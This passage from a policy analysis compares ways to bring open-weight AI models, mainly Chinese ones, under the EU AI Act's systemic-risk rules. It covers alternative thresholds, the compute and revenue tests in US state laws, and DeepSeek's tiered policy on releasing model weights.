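However, designation would add few providers. Among the Chinese developers with near-frontier models below the threshold, Alibaba already has a model above it, Qwen3-Max, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Moonshot probably has one in K3. Designation would add Z.ai, and also DeepSeek if V4-Pro turned out to be below 10^25 FLOP. The compute threshold itself is a bigger obstacle to keeping the class small, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will be above it by the end of 2026.

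Limited staffing makes this more pressing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers were about to take effect. That is about one person for every two models in the forecast. Spending time on three-year-old models above the threshold would leave those staff less time for a new open model below it.

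### The debate on moving the threshold

After R1 appeared in January 2025, observers could see reasons to raise or lower the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that raising it would reduce the "large numbers of models" that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier suggested it would currently cover. That would suit the Commission's plans to simplify its digital rules. Lowering it would acknowledge that DeepSeek had shown other developers how to use less compute. The firm also pointed to designation as a way to handle such models without moving the threshold.

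In November 2025 Meyers and colleagues asked the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute thresholds, arguing that distillation, fine-tuning and smaller specialised models might soon make compute a poor guide to risk.

In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated, but the Commission still hadn't committed to doing so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, an undated notice from the same news service, MLex, said the Commission would brief member states in September on plans for an update. If the briefing was planned for September 2025, it had not led to a commitment seven months later, but if it was planned for 2026, the Commission had begun to move toward an update.

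The Commission can change the compute figure and add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act, without new legislation. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. A proposal could therefore become law much faster than the Omnibus did, if the Commission can decide what to propose.

### Five alternatives applied to the same models

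The next table applies five possible triggers to models that were below the threshold or close to it. Each needs a specific value, and the values here are illustrations:

- a compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP
- a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, plus any model within 8 points of the best score on the Epoch index at its release
- 500 billion stored parameters
- the present threshold, with the training compute of every known teacher model added
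- any model from a company that has another model above 10^25 FLOP

The table includes two small models, Qwen3-8B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek distilled from R1, to check whether a trigger catches too much.

| Model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP or near the top score | 500 billion parameters | Teachers' compute counted | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | If V4-Pro is over |
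| Qwen3-235B-A22B, July 2025 update | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | No | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if extraction is proven | If K3 is over |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | Probably not | No | Unknown | If V4-Pro is over |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | Borderline | Yes | Probably | Only through its own compute |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | No | Probably | Yes |
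| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Yes | No | No | No | If V4-Pro is over |

The lower threshold catches every model, including two that nobody considers close to the frontier. A threshold of 3 x 10^24 would do only slightly better. The original K2 and Qwen3-14B both used almost exactly that much training compute, so no compute threshold separates them. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^24 operations cost about $700,000 in 2024, which many small companies could afford.

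Raising the threshold and adding benchmarks gives the best results in the table. It keeps the capable models and drops both small models and old ones such as GPT-4, which now falls far outside the 8-point margin. Kimi K3 would also fall below the higher compute threshold, as would nearly every model a few months behind the leaders, so whether these models were covered would depend on their benchmark scores.

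The weakness is measurement, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 spans about 11 points, so chance would decide whether many models fell within an 8-point margin. A single index also hides differences between skills, as K2 Thinking's weak hacking results show. Several tests, including private ones, would be harder to game than one index. If the Commission published the tests, a developer could run them on a finished model before release, though not before training.

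A limit on stored parameters would catch R1, K2 Thinking and V4-Pro but miss gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored higher than K2 Thinking with a quarter as many parameters. It would also penalise mixture-of-experts designs for their size on disk. But the developer knows the number before training starts, and anyone can check it in the downloaded files. Exceeding the limit could prompt an official to test a model without having any legal effect.

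Counting teachers' compute produces the oddest results. If the Qwen2.5 model that wrote Alibaba's synthetic text was the 72-billion-parameter version, it adds 7.8 x 10^24 FLOP to every Qwen3 model. Qwen3-8B also learned from larger Qwen3 models. With 4.8 x 10^24 for one of those and 1.7 x 10^24 of its own, the small model reaches

(7.8 + 4.8 + 1.7) x 10^24 = 1.43 x 10^25 FLOP,

well over the threshold. The Qwen model distilled from R1, which gained far more from its teacher, comes to between 7.6 and 8.7 x 10^24 and stays below it.

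Parentage is also hard to prove when a model was trained on another model's output. Outsiders could trace Rakuten's model to DeepSeek because its configuration files matched DeepSeek's, but training on a teacher model's output leaves no such file. The Guidelines already count the compute behind reused weights, so a new parentage rule would add only training on outputs, which outsiders can't check.

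A trigger based on the company is simple to apply once a company is covered, and the developer knows about it in advance. But it covers everything the company releases, down to Qwen3-8B, unless lawmakers exempt small models. It would also have missed DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2025, when neither is known to have had a model above 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers could use revenue or research spending instead of compute to decide which companies to cover, though a young company can produce a strong model before it earns much.

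### What the American state laws would do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act combines a compute test with a revenue test. It covers "frontier models" trained on more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach, and Illinois also combines a 10^26 threshold with a revenue test.

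The compute test decides every case here.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 x 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 x 10^24 | 10% |
| Kimi K3, if trained on as much text as V4-Pro | 2.1 x 10^25 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 x 10^25 | 66% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 x 10^26 | 500% |

None of the Chinese open models comes close to the compute threshold in these laws. Even GPT-5 would fall below it on Epoch AI's speculative estimate. The revenue test doesn't bring the Chinese models into scope, because it applies only to developers that have already passed the compute test. Alibaba's revenue is many times $500 million, but that doesn't change how these laws treat Qwen3-235B-A22B.

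The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further on distillation by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek-V3's reported $5.576 million would have just exceeded that amount. But GPT-4, the most likely source of model-written text in V3's training data, would not have counted as a frontier model because its training used about a fifth of the required 10^26 operations.

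The American laws have no equivalent of designation, so an official can't apply them to a capable model trained with little compute. This gives developers more certainty than the EU's rules do, but the laws miss every open-weight model discussed here.

### Chinese developers begin to hold weights back

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a systemic risk policy that makes the release of future weights conditional on safety assessments. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area by comparing it with existing models, rather than by its overall ranking.

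| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, mitigation and committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Committee approval and written evidence of a safety margin below the company's "red lines", the risks it won't accept |

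DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval for the website or API doesn't authorise publication of the weights, and that DeepSeek hasn't closed any particular model. The company will also consider releasing L2 models in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

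This trigger is based on capability, with no compute figure, and it has the measurement problem. On CAISI's figures, K2 Thinking would have been L2 on one hacking test, CVE-Bench, where it beat OpenAI's gpt-oss, but L1 on another, Cybench, where it trailed. The reference models also change, so whenever a rival publishes stronger weights, DeepSeek can release a more capable model under the L1 rules, even though the model is no safer.

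Other companies have acted without publishing such a scheme. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026.

Alibaba still publishes smaller models, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B in December, but no longer publishes its flagship. If it distils the smaller models from the flagship, the legal count will leave out the flagship's training compute, a problem Pistillo and Villalobos warned about.

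Ding and Anderson describe a draft from China's Ministry of Commerce that would ban exports of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and might restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. China's standards body has also begun drafting rules for how developers release open models. If the export draft becomes law, European users might never receive the most capable Chinese weights, and the Commission would then have none of them to designate.

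### What designation would add to these limits

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes Measure 4.2 of the EU's code, under which companies decide whether to develop and release a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. DeepSeek's policy now promises something similar for its weights, regardless of training compute, so V4-Flash's successors would get an assessment that the AI Act doesn't clearly require.

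The stricter class would add more outside checks on DeepSeek's safety work. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes a committee of at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. The company keeps the written record of the safety margin and says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly keep voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Under the stricter class, independent evaluators would normally test the model, the Commission could demand the record, and a breach could lead to a fine.

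Designation would also cover companies that have made no safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison listed a safety framework for each of five Western developers, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, an October 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models (about 31) from nine leading Chinese developers. Many of the others were presumably too small to matter, so the figure overstates the neglect, but it doesn't suggest that testing before release is routine.

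Timing limits all of this. DeepSeek's committee decides before the weights are public, while the Commission may first hear of a model below the threshold when it appears on Hugging Face. Designating V4-Pro now would subject later versions built on the same base to the stricter duties before their release, because the Commission treats them as one model. A successor with its own pre-training run would start outside the class unless its compute or a new designation brought it in.
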